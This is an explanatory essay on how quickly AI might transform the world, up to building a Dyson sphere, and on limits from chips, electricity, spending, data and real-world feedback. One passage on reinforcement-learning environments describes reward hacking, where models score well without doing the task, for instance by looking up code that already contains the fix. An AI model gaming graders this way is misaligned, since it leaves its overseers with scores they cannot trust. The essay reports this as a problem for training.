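# How fast AI could transform the world, up to Dyson spheres, and what limits the pace

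## The claim that AI will transform the world within years

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. The leading systems have improved quickly since about 2020, and researchers, economists and company heads disagree about what will happen once AI can do most of the thinking that people do for a living. Some expect the physical world to become unrecognisable a few years later, while others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin put the low end of thoughtful opinion at an extra 0.3 percentage points of economic growth a year and the high end at growth of 1,000% a year or more.

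### What proponents of the fast view expect

Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has given one of the boldest short statements of the fast view. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, quote her as arguing that once AI systems have taken over AI research, a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent things far faster than people could, including more powerful AI. "A year or two into this process", she thinks, they would probably develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel at close to light speed, or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds objects molecule by molecule).

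The statement is conditional, and Cotra has also estimated when its condition might be met. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, posted on her blog Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of that year, including both ideas and implementation, with no humans needed. She thought this much more likely within three to five years. With her further year or two, the most exotic technologies could arrive in the early 2030s.

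Her account to 80,000 Hours was somewhat more gradual. She expects that, probably in the early 2030s, AI will beat the best human experts at anything they can do remotely from a computer. Such systems could use human labour to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two they might control enough machinery to gather raw materials, run chip factories and so make more of themselves. If the first year or two goes into getting hold of factories, that is a little hard to reconcile with starships in the same period, unless the inventing happens in parallel. She also sees a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

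Researchers call the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it *takeoff*. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra proposes to measure takeoff by how fast physical technology advances once AI does all the scientists' intellectual work. The measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, each calendar year would then bring in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. On the fast view, AI improves its own software until, within months, it is unfathomably more capable than people. It then needs only months, weeks or even days to produce technology that would have taken humans centuries. On the "slow" view, AI cannot advance this quickly until machines have also automated the physical side of making AI, including chip plants. That takes longer, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within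 years. Cotra suspects that most people who do not fear AI expect no takeoff at all. They expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down.

Other prominent people hold views close to hers. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, think radical change is likely within a decade. In *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, goes further in one respect. He believes we have already entered the "singularity", by which he means a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. His example was an AI system that, on the third day of its run, produced a complete proof of a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. Examples like this one are evidence of how well AI can think, but a proof requires no physical construction, so they don't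 show how fast anyone can build.

Others also expect AI to have large effects, but more slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing with Kokotajlo and others in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to bring gradual, year-on-year improvement, as electricity and the internet did. They think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but that the pace will depend on how quickly it is adopted. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

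### Terms that the argument depends on

People disagree partly because they mean different things by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade, which is hard to reconcile with AI that can do every job. When she pressed them, they switched to a weaker definition, which AI already more or less met.

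The claim that AI will transform the world within years relies on a strong definition of AGI as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who expects "AGI" in two years but little change afterwards may mean something weaker by the term.

An *intelligence explosion* is accelerating growth in AI capability, driven by AI improving AI. In principle, much of it could happen inside existing data centres. An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth in physical production once machines build and run the factories that make more machines. It requires mines, power stations and land. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat a burst of new technology as a further step, distinct from both. Separating the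 intelligence and industrial explosions is useful because someone can accept the first and still doubt that factories would follow nearly as fast.

Economists would look for such a transformation in world output, which has grown by roughly 3% a year in modern times. *Explosive growth* means growth of about 30% a year or more. Growth rates are often easier to understand as *doubling times*, the time a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g, so it is 23 years at 3% and 2.3 years at 30%.

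An economy that grows by 3% a year is 1.34 times its starting size after ten years, while one that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large. Annual doubling is a fair example of the fast view, because even Kokotajlo's plan for deliberately slowing AI down, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it, has the economy growing at roughly that rate.

### Why a Dyson sphere serves as the test case

Growth figures don't show what an economy could build. Denain and Ho note that if AGI raised world output a hundredfold, that figure alone would not show whether humans had spread to the stars or learned to upload their brains. It therefore helps to argue about a particular technology, and the Dyson sphere is the most demanding of the common examples.

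The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture most of its light. The buildable version is a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of separate collectors, each on its own orbit, rather than the solid shell people often picture. Unlike a new drug, which might come out of one laboratory, a Dyson swarm would need inventions that nobody has yet made, an industry vastly larger than today's, and construction in space. A forecast about it therefore tests every part of the claim that AI will transform the world within years.

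The best-known numbers come from Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led OpenAI's work on making language models behave as people intend. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a podcast episode from autumn 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked him when there would be AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, but the figures were already six to nine months old, and he called all of them "pretty made up". When he tried to rebuild the estimate from its parts on the podcast, he got nearer 60% by 2040, and he did not know which figure he would endorse on reflection.

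Christiano gave roughly even odds that, within about four years, AI would be smart enough to stand in for human workers. He also gave roughly even odds that it could then take on jobs without a long period of collecting data and changing workflows. Together these imply about a one-in-four chance, which he lowered to account for deliberate slowdowns, clumsy deployment and the possibility that companies would not build large enough models in time. He estimated that a Dyson sphere would follow only a couple of years after AI was doing human jobs, and thought this was perhaps on the long side among Patel's guests. Starting from AI that does literally all human cognitive labour, he guessed the wait would be weeks or months.

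He called the required industrialisation "crazy" and was unsure that technology could develop so fast, but most of the doubt he spelled out was about AI and its deployment. A reader who thinks factories and rockets are the hard part would probably arrive at numbers well below his.

Christiano has since become more confident about the AI part. In lectures from November 2026 (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI automates AI research. That could soon mean billions of AI agents that outdo the best humans at almost everything. The pace also depends partly on what people choose to do, and Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now.

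### Able to build, building, and built

In 2023 Christiano called the wording of the question slightly odd, saying that the ability to build a Dyson sphere belongs to a civilisation and depends on a lot of physical infrastructure. One commenter on *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold that took up his estimate, asked whether the AI only had to devise plans or also had to command enough industry to produce a sphere by the stated date. Another proposed asking instead when serious construction would begin.

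These are different events, and years or decades could separate them:

- AI is able to build a Dyson sphere when it has workable designs and could marshal the industry to carry them out.
- A sphere is under construction when collectors are going into orbit around the Sun in growing numbers. A swarm yields power from its first collector, so it can be useful long before it is complete.
- A sphere is finished when it captures most of the Sun's light.

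Christiano's 15% and 40% are his estimates of the chance that AI will be able to build a Dyson sphere. He then spoke loosely of a "2030 Dyson sphere", so a listener could understandably think he was predicting when one would be finished.

A Dyson sphere might be finished long after AI becomes able to build one. Christiano took a Dyson sphere to mean about a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, or roughly half of the Sun's output. Humanity currently uses about one ten-thousandth as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. Getting from today's energy use to a Dyson sphere therefore requires an increase of about ten trillion times, or 43 doublings. At one doubling a year, far faster than any growth in economic history, that would take 43 years. To do it in two years, energy supply would have to double every 17 days. Someone could therefore expect explosive growth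 in the 2030s but no finished sphere before the 2070s.

### The chain from chips to a changed world

For AI to transform the physical world within years, several things have to go quickly, each drawing on the one before:

1. AI developers need inputs: chips, electricity, data and the money to pay for them.
2. Those inputs have to yield better AI, increasingly with AI doing the research.
3. Better AI has to yield new technology, which usually takes experiments as well as thought.
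4. Mines, factories and launch sites have to turn the technology into physical things in large numbers.
5. People, firms and governments have to use the results, or at least allow others to.

Cotra stressed to 80,000 Hours that better software is only one of the ways AI could help make more AI. Factory machines make chips, other machines make those machines, and so on down to raw materials. If AI and robots came to run that entire stack, physical production would supply the chips and power with which the chain begins, and each round could go faster than the last.

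A delay at one link holds up only what depends on it. If a chip factory takes four years to build, and an AI designs a better chip in a week that only a new factory can make, production still can't start for four years. Work that runs on existing chips continues in the meantime. One link can also lag another by years. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 50% chance that by 2034 there will be AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but only a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Reading 2034 as his forecast for when AI will be doing office work would therefore be wrong, perhaps by a decade.

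A slow link also doesn't have to be a permanent barrier. The factory in the example opens after four years, and firms can start on several at once. Cotra complains that sceptics tend to assume bottlenecks in general. She says the specific ones might pull growth down from a peak of 1,000% a year, but she sees no reason in them to think that it must stop at 2%, or even at 10%. By her account, sceptics reply that a neat story of rapid progress always omits some source of drag, and that people could have told the same story about television or the computer.

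Neither of these general replies gives the length of any particular delay, and Denain and Ho find that hardly anyone has tried to estimate it for the technologies in question. They consider it quite plausible that AI would soon far surpass human experts once it had automated AI research. But they doubt the next assumption, that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main reason nobody has yet built nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere.

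## Chips, electricity and money as limits on AI

So far, AI has improved alongside a steep rise in *compute*, the chips used to train and run AI and the computing work they do. If chips, electricity or money run short before AI can take over AI research, the later stages of AI's transformation of the world will be delayed.

### How compute becomes capability

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, chips feed text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, and an efficient training run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters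 therefore needs about 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with ten times as many parameters also needs ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as many operations.

According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the research institute Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind, recent models gained about 14 percentage points on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, for every tenfold increase in training compute. Steady progress on such a test therefore takes exponential growth in compute. Differences in compute account for a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores between models, so better designs and data could also raise scores substantially.

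Developers can also spend more compute on running a model, or *inference*. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, made this far more worthwhile from September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Inference depends heavily on memory, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters for every step of output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Each step moves about 500 gigabytes of parameters. The rack can use the same transfer to serve many people at once, but for short requests arithmetic becomes the limit at around 870 users. After calibrating its calculations against real tests, Epoch estimated that all the Nvidia chips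 of the latest generation sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. The low figure is for the very long inputs typical of AI agents.

The low figure is enough to run about 14 million agents at once, at 35 tokens per second each. Christiano expects billions. Epoch estimates that inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, these chips and their successors could run a billion such agents by about mid-2029, or sooner if models become more efficient and later if they get larger.

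### How fast the supply is growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4. The trend is least certain after early 2025, because companies have disclosed little about their biggest models since then.

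Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Power demand grows more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt. In 2025, Epoch projected that the power demand of frontier AI would rise about 2.1-fold a year.

In September 2026 the largest AI data center by power was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts (MW). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, slightly higher, at 1,037 MW. These power estimates are typically accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so the order of the two sites could easily be wrong. Colossus 2 still leads in computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.5 million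 Nvidia H100 chips.

The total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a larger share of its chips, and that can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. The largest training run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity, but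 at Epoch's growth rates from that year, the largest run would need all of the world's capacity in five to seven years.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because better chips and methods appear in the meantime. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027.

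AI would keep improving if growth in training compute slowed. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the yearly gain on a test like GPQA would fall from about 10 points to about 6.

### Whether training can keep growing until 2030

The most detailed study of the physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024. It concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Training compute would have to grow fourfold a year from 2024 to reach that size, and Grok 4 was ahead of that pace in 2025. Epoch expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips.

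Delays inside the computers also limit the size of a training run. A model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts on the next, and signals take time to pass between chips. Epoch puts this limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, at least 15 times the size of the 2030 run, so it is unlikely to matter this decade.

Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 MW, and scaled its compute up 5,000-fold. It then assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that simpler arithmetic would halve the power needed, and that training would last three times as long. Together these assumptions bring the requirement down to about 6 gigawatts (GW). But Epoch's 2025 report cites signs that training times have settled at around two months, slightly less than Llama's 72 days. Without longer training, the same run would need about 17 GW.

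That is more than seven times the power of the largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 GW in 2028. Developers could link several sites, and Epoch thought a single company might secure between 2 and 45 GW this way, with a best guess of 8 GW. So the 2030 run is still possible, but with less power to spare than one would expect from the headline figure.

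### Lead times for chips and memory

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with very short-wavelength light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this. New factories take years to open. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

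AI chip output has grown much faster than chip factory capacity, partly because AI chips started as a small share of production. TSMC's capacity to process silicon wafers grew about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. Epoch estimated that Nvidia's H100s would use about 5% of the relevant production line in 2024, so chipmakers can make many more AI chips by making fewer for phones. Epoch also found that giving AI all of TSMC's advanced capacity would allow roughly ten times more compute by 2030 than in its main projection. Further growth would then depend on new factories.

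The tighter limits in 2024 were packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the memory itself. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity that year. *High-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that can feed data to a processor very quickly, has been harder to expand. Forecasts in 2024 put growth in its output or demand at 45–60% a year. SK Hynix, the leading supplier, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Memory now accounts for nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

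Countries without access to the leading chip factories are further behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own chips and has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Lead times for electricity

Power is cheap compared with the chips it runs. Epoch calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware, rising to 40% by 2030. AI companies can therefore afford to outbid most other buyers of electricity. What they can't easily buy is time, as Epoch's figures for the United States show:

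| Item | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Electrical transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | About 2 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years in the queue |
| Power station of more than 3 GW | About 5 years |
| Transmission line | About 10 years |

A company that depends on new transmission lines could wait until the mid-2030s for power, while one that builds its own gas plant beside the data centre might start within two years. Many companies therefore plan to generate their own power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals of 2025 were for off-grid campuses of several gigawatts. These are only proposals, and gas plants need pipelines and turbines too. But the United States has expanded gas power quickly before, adding a net 250 GW between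 2000 and 2010.

Governments can also delay projects that have money and equipment. Data-centre approvals have been paused in Texas, which has one of the world's three largest AI sites. A pause in one state may mostly push construction elsewhere, but North America has 80% of the power capacity in 2025 proposals, so similar decisions across the region would slow AI much more.

### Spending and revenue

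Epoch expects worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies behind it. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year.

Spending would have to grow much faster to keep compute quadrupling each year once the leading developers can no longer increase their share. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so spending would need to rise 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030 and about $140 trillion in 2032, more than the world now produces in a year. Epoch concludes that this growth could continue only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

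Proponents of the fast view expect this. Employers pay workers about $60 trillion a year worldwide, so an investor could sensibly spend trillions on AI able to do even a fraction of their work. But investors have to pay for the chips before the extra growth arrives, so they need enough revenue along the way to keep believing that growth will come.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, about four times the rate of a year before. The revenue growth makes a near-term collapse in demand look less likely, but one company's success doesn't show that spending a trillion dollars a year will pay off.

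Demand for AI computing seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that AI use, measured in tokens, was growing roughly tenfold a year, though it relied on imperfect proxies such as Google's traffic. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic tightening usage limits at peak hours and OpenAI closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. Scarcity attracts investment, but in the meantime developers can't train models on the chips that are serving customers.

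### Where annual doubling would lead

If the power of the largest site doubled every year from 1 GW, close to the present record, it would reach 512 GW after nine years, more than the United States generated on average in 2023. After about 12 years, in the late 2030s, it would match the world's average electricity generation of about 3,500 GW. No single site will use that much power on today's grid, so growth has to slow. It may already be slowing, since Fairwater's planned 2.3 GW in 2028 implies a doubling time of nearly a year and a half.

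But computing power could grow a great deal before the trend becomes impossible. If the largest site's power draw doubled every year for five more years, it would reach 32 GW, about 7% of average US generation. The chips used for training have delivered about 28% more operations per watt each year. If that continued, the site would have about 110 times the computing power of today's largest. Sceptics are right that the exponential growth can't continue for long, but that doesn't settle whether it will end before or after AI can do its own research.

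### Getting more from the same hardware

Developers can also make progress without more chips, by finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less compute. Nobody has measured the rate of this progress very precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Halving every five months would add as much each year as the fivefold growth in training compute, while halving every 14 months would add less than a doubling.

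Estimates for inference vary even more. Epoch finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 today might cost between about $1 and $111 in a year. These figures probably overstate what algorithms alone contribute, because cheaper chips also reduce the cost. Tuning hardware and software for a particular job can also help. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

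So a limit on chips isn't the same as a limit on AI. Still, researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and one of the main disputes about an intelligence explosion is how much this would slow AI research done by AI. Epoch's 2025 report treats better algorithms mainly as ways to use more compute, but it calls this a key uncertainty and says capabilities could improve faster than it forecasts.

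### How much room physics leaves

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that *effective compute* could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. Effective compute treats an algorithm that halves the work as equal to twice as many chips.

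Rough arithmetic shows how much of this could come from energy. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 and held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The world had perhaps 16 million in operation, so at the same power per chip, AI as a whole had around 18 GW. Humanity uses about a thousand times that much energy, and the sunlight reaching Earth is another 10,000 times greater. Energy on Earth therefore allows at most about seven more orders of magnitude, even with solar panels covering the whole planet. A Dyson sphere of the size Christiano described would add about nine more.

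That makes 16 orders of magnitude at most, so the remaining 4 to 14 would have to come from better chips and algorithms. At the recent rate of improvement, chips take more than nine years to become ten times as efficient. Gains from algorithms are much harder to bound, because nobody knows the minimum compute a given level of intelligence requires. It's also unclear what so much effective compute would achieve. Training compute for leading language models has grown by about four orders of magnitude since 2020, and a relationship between compute and performance observed over that range may not hold over another 20.

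Even a small part of this headroom would be enormous, so the laws of physics are unlikely to stop AI in the next decade or two. How quickly anyone could use the headroom depends on how soon people or robots can build the factories and power plants.

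## Data and real-world feedback as limits on AI

Training AI requires data as well as chips. Developers use three kinds of data, which differ greatly in how hard they are to get. Human writing already exists in bulk. Tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as programming exercises, cost money to make, but a model can practise on them as fast as its chips run. Real-world experience, such as driving on public roads or handling a company's invoices, builds up only as fast as the events themselves happen. If AI needs a great deal of this experience before it can replace people, more chips alone won't bring about the rapid change described in the fast view.

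### How a model learns from each kind of data

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The text contains the right answer, so every token provides a correction. The model picks up facts, grammar and a good deal of reasoning this way, but it is learning to continue the kind of text people have already written.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns by trial and error. It receives a task and a set of possible actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for an Epoch AI newsletter, explain that common methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Developers want at least one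 success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempt at a task can run to thousands of tokens and yield only one score, so each token provides much less information than in pretraining. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that it rewards whatever works, including methods nobody has written down.

Developers can train AI on real-world experience through imitation or trial and error. A car company, for example, can train its software to imitate recordings of human drivers, or let the software drive and correct its mistakes. But real-world feedback can be much slower to get than feedback in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds. To find out how cyclists react to a hesitant robotaxi, the company has to test one on streets where people cycle.

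### Forecasts that text would run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known forecast of a text shortage, *Will we run out of data?*, in 2022 and later revised it with figures for 2024. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each input, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

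They then judged that only 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, was good enough to train on without much loss. But a model can read the same text several times, which they counted as multiplying its value by up to five. These two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

For demand, they combined two projections. The first extended the trend in dataset size, with the largest datasets holding around 10 trillion tokens and growing 2.4-fold a year. The second calculated how many tokens developers would need to use their compute efficiently. At six operations per parameter per token and an efficient ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C operations needs √(20C/6) tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion, which is the entire stock. They expected developers to be using the whole stock at some point between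 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained models on more than the efficient amount of text, which makes the models cheaper to run.

By the same formula, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the stock, if all of it went into pretraining. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would require about 800 trillion, twice the stock. So if developers had simply kept scaling up pretraining, text probably would have run short this decade.

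Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably find other sources of data before a shortage stalled AI, though some obvious ones looked poor. Ten million people typing all day could write 70 trillion words a year, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Social media and private messages might hold two quadrillion tokens, but using them would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate privacy. The earliest date in the forecast has now arrived, and the best models are still improving.

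### What developers did instead

The simplest remedy is to reuse the same text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating text and adding program code made up for losing up to three quarters of the text. But the benefit shrinks with each repetition, so reuse provides only a one-time increase in the effective supply.

Models can also write their own training data, known as *synthetic data*. OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, the largest open archive of the web. But a model tends to reproduce common patterns and leave out rare ones. When each new model trains on the previous one's output, it sees fewer unusual cases, and the text becomes more uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in human writing reduces the damage, but *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*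 (2025) still lists two unsolved problems: synthetic text is less varied than human language, and nobody can reliably verify it on open-ended subjects.

Synthetic data works much better when a computer can check it. A developer can have a model write a thousand solutions to a problem and keep only the correct ones. The check adds information the model did not have, namely which guesses were right. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves olympiad geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples.

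Much of the industry's effort now goes into *reinforcement-learning environments*, software in which a model acts and a grader scores it. An environment might be a code repository with a failing test, or a copy of Airbnb's website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, learned from mathematics and coding problems. Developers have since added office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, a category that Barber and Denain found was growing quickly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major gains of the preceding months to more compute for reinforcement learning. They are industry analysts who had predicted this, but their account fits the faster progress of reasoning models since late 2024.

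People still have to make the tasks that are marked automatically. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and a copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks if it all went on them. The leading developers can afford this, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion.

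Good training tasks are harder to buy than large numbers of tasks. Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Designers need many rounds to close such loopholes, and managing the people who write the tasks is also difficult. One researcher complained that many of the website copies made for training are too buggy to use. AI may take over more of this work, but someone still has to check that a high score means the model did the task.

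Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has invested in an environment company, as "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", the method used to train AI in them.

### The argument that AI has to learn in the world

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can learn everything it needs from practice inside AI companies. In a set of slides, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing.

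They argue that some failures appear only when people use a system for real work. Fixing these failures makes the system good enough for harder uses, which reveal more failures. Each round has to wait for people to adopt the previous version. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but partly critical account of their view, describes a sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Much of the information AI would need to do a job is also hard to get, because workers have never written it down or companies keep it secret.

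In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor call strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment, so they don't expect anyone to develop it in a laboratory by making language models larger. They think it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. AI that improves its own design wouldn't remove this limit, because many of the obstacles are outside the AI system, as their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains. This is one of their deepest disagreements with AI 2027, which predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research.

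Narayanan explained the argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra. He thinks AI can learn to handle rare cases without engineers programming each one by hand, but often only "within real organizations doing real tasks". He also pointed out that mistakes do more harm in some jobs than in others. By his account, AI research assistants became useful before AI shopping agents because a poor paragraph in a report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

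He said that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He admits that deciding whether an agent had met these tests would still take some judgement.

### Self-driving cars

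Second Thoughts contrasts Waymo, whose technology took about 20 years to develop, with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that needed three hours of training to play chess better than any human. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself because the rules of chess are enough to simulate the game perfectly. MIT Technology Review's *The technique that taught AI to play Go* (2019) pointed out that a car can't learn from its mistakes in the same way, because a mistake on the road could kill someone.

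Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. It took until early 2023 to complete a million miles with no human driver in the car, a milestone reported in Waymo's *First million rider-only miles* (2023). The total then grew quickly, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and Waymo's own later counts:

| Date | Total miles with no human driver |
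|---|---|
| February 2023 | Just over 1 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

Waymo's fleet drove a million miles about every two days in the second quarter of 2026. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million trips in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It used crash reports that US regulators require, and its figures for human drivers leave out freeways.

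Proving that a car is safe takes a lot of driving, even if the car has nothing left to learn. According to Waymo, human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. An average driver would most likely have none in a million miles, so Waymo's first million could show very little about serious crashes. To establish with 95% confidence that its cars beat the human rate, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, because an average human driver has a 5% chance of getting that far without one. A larger fleet could cover those miles sooner, but a smarter AI would still have to drive them unless regulators and passengers were willing to trust a simulation.

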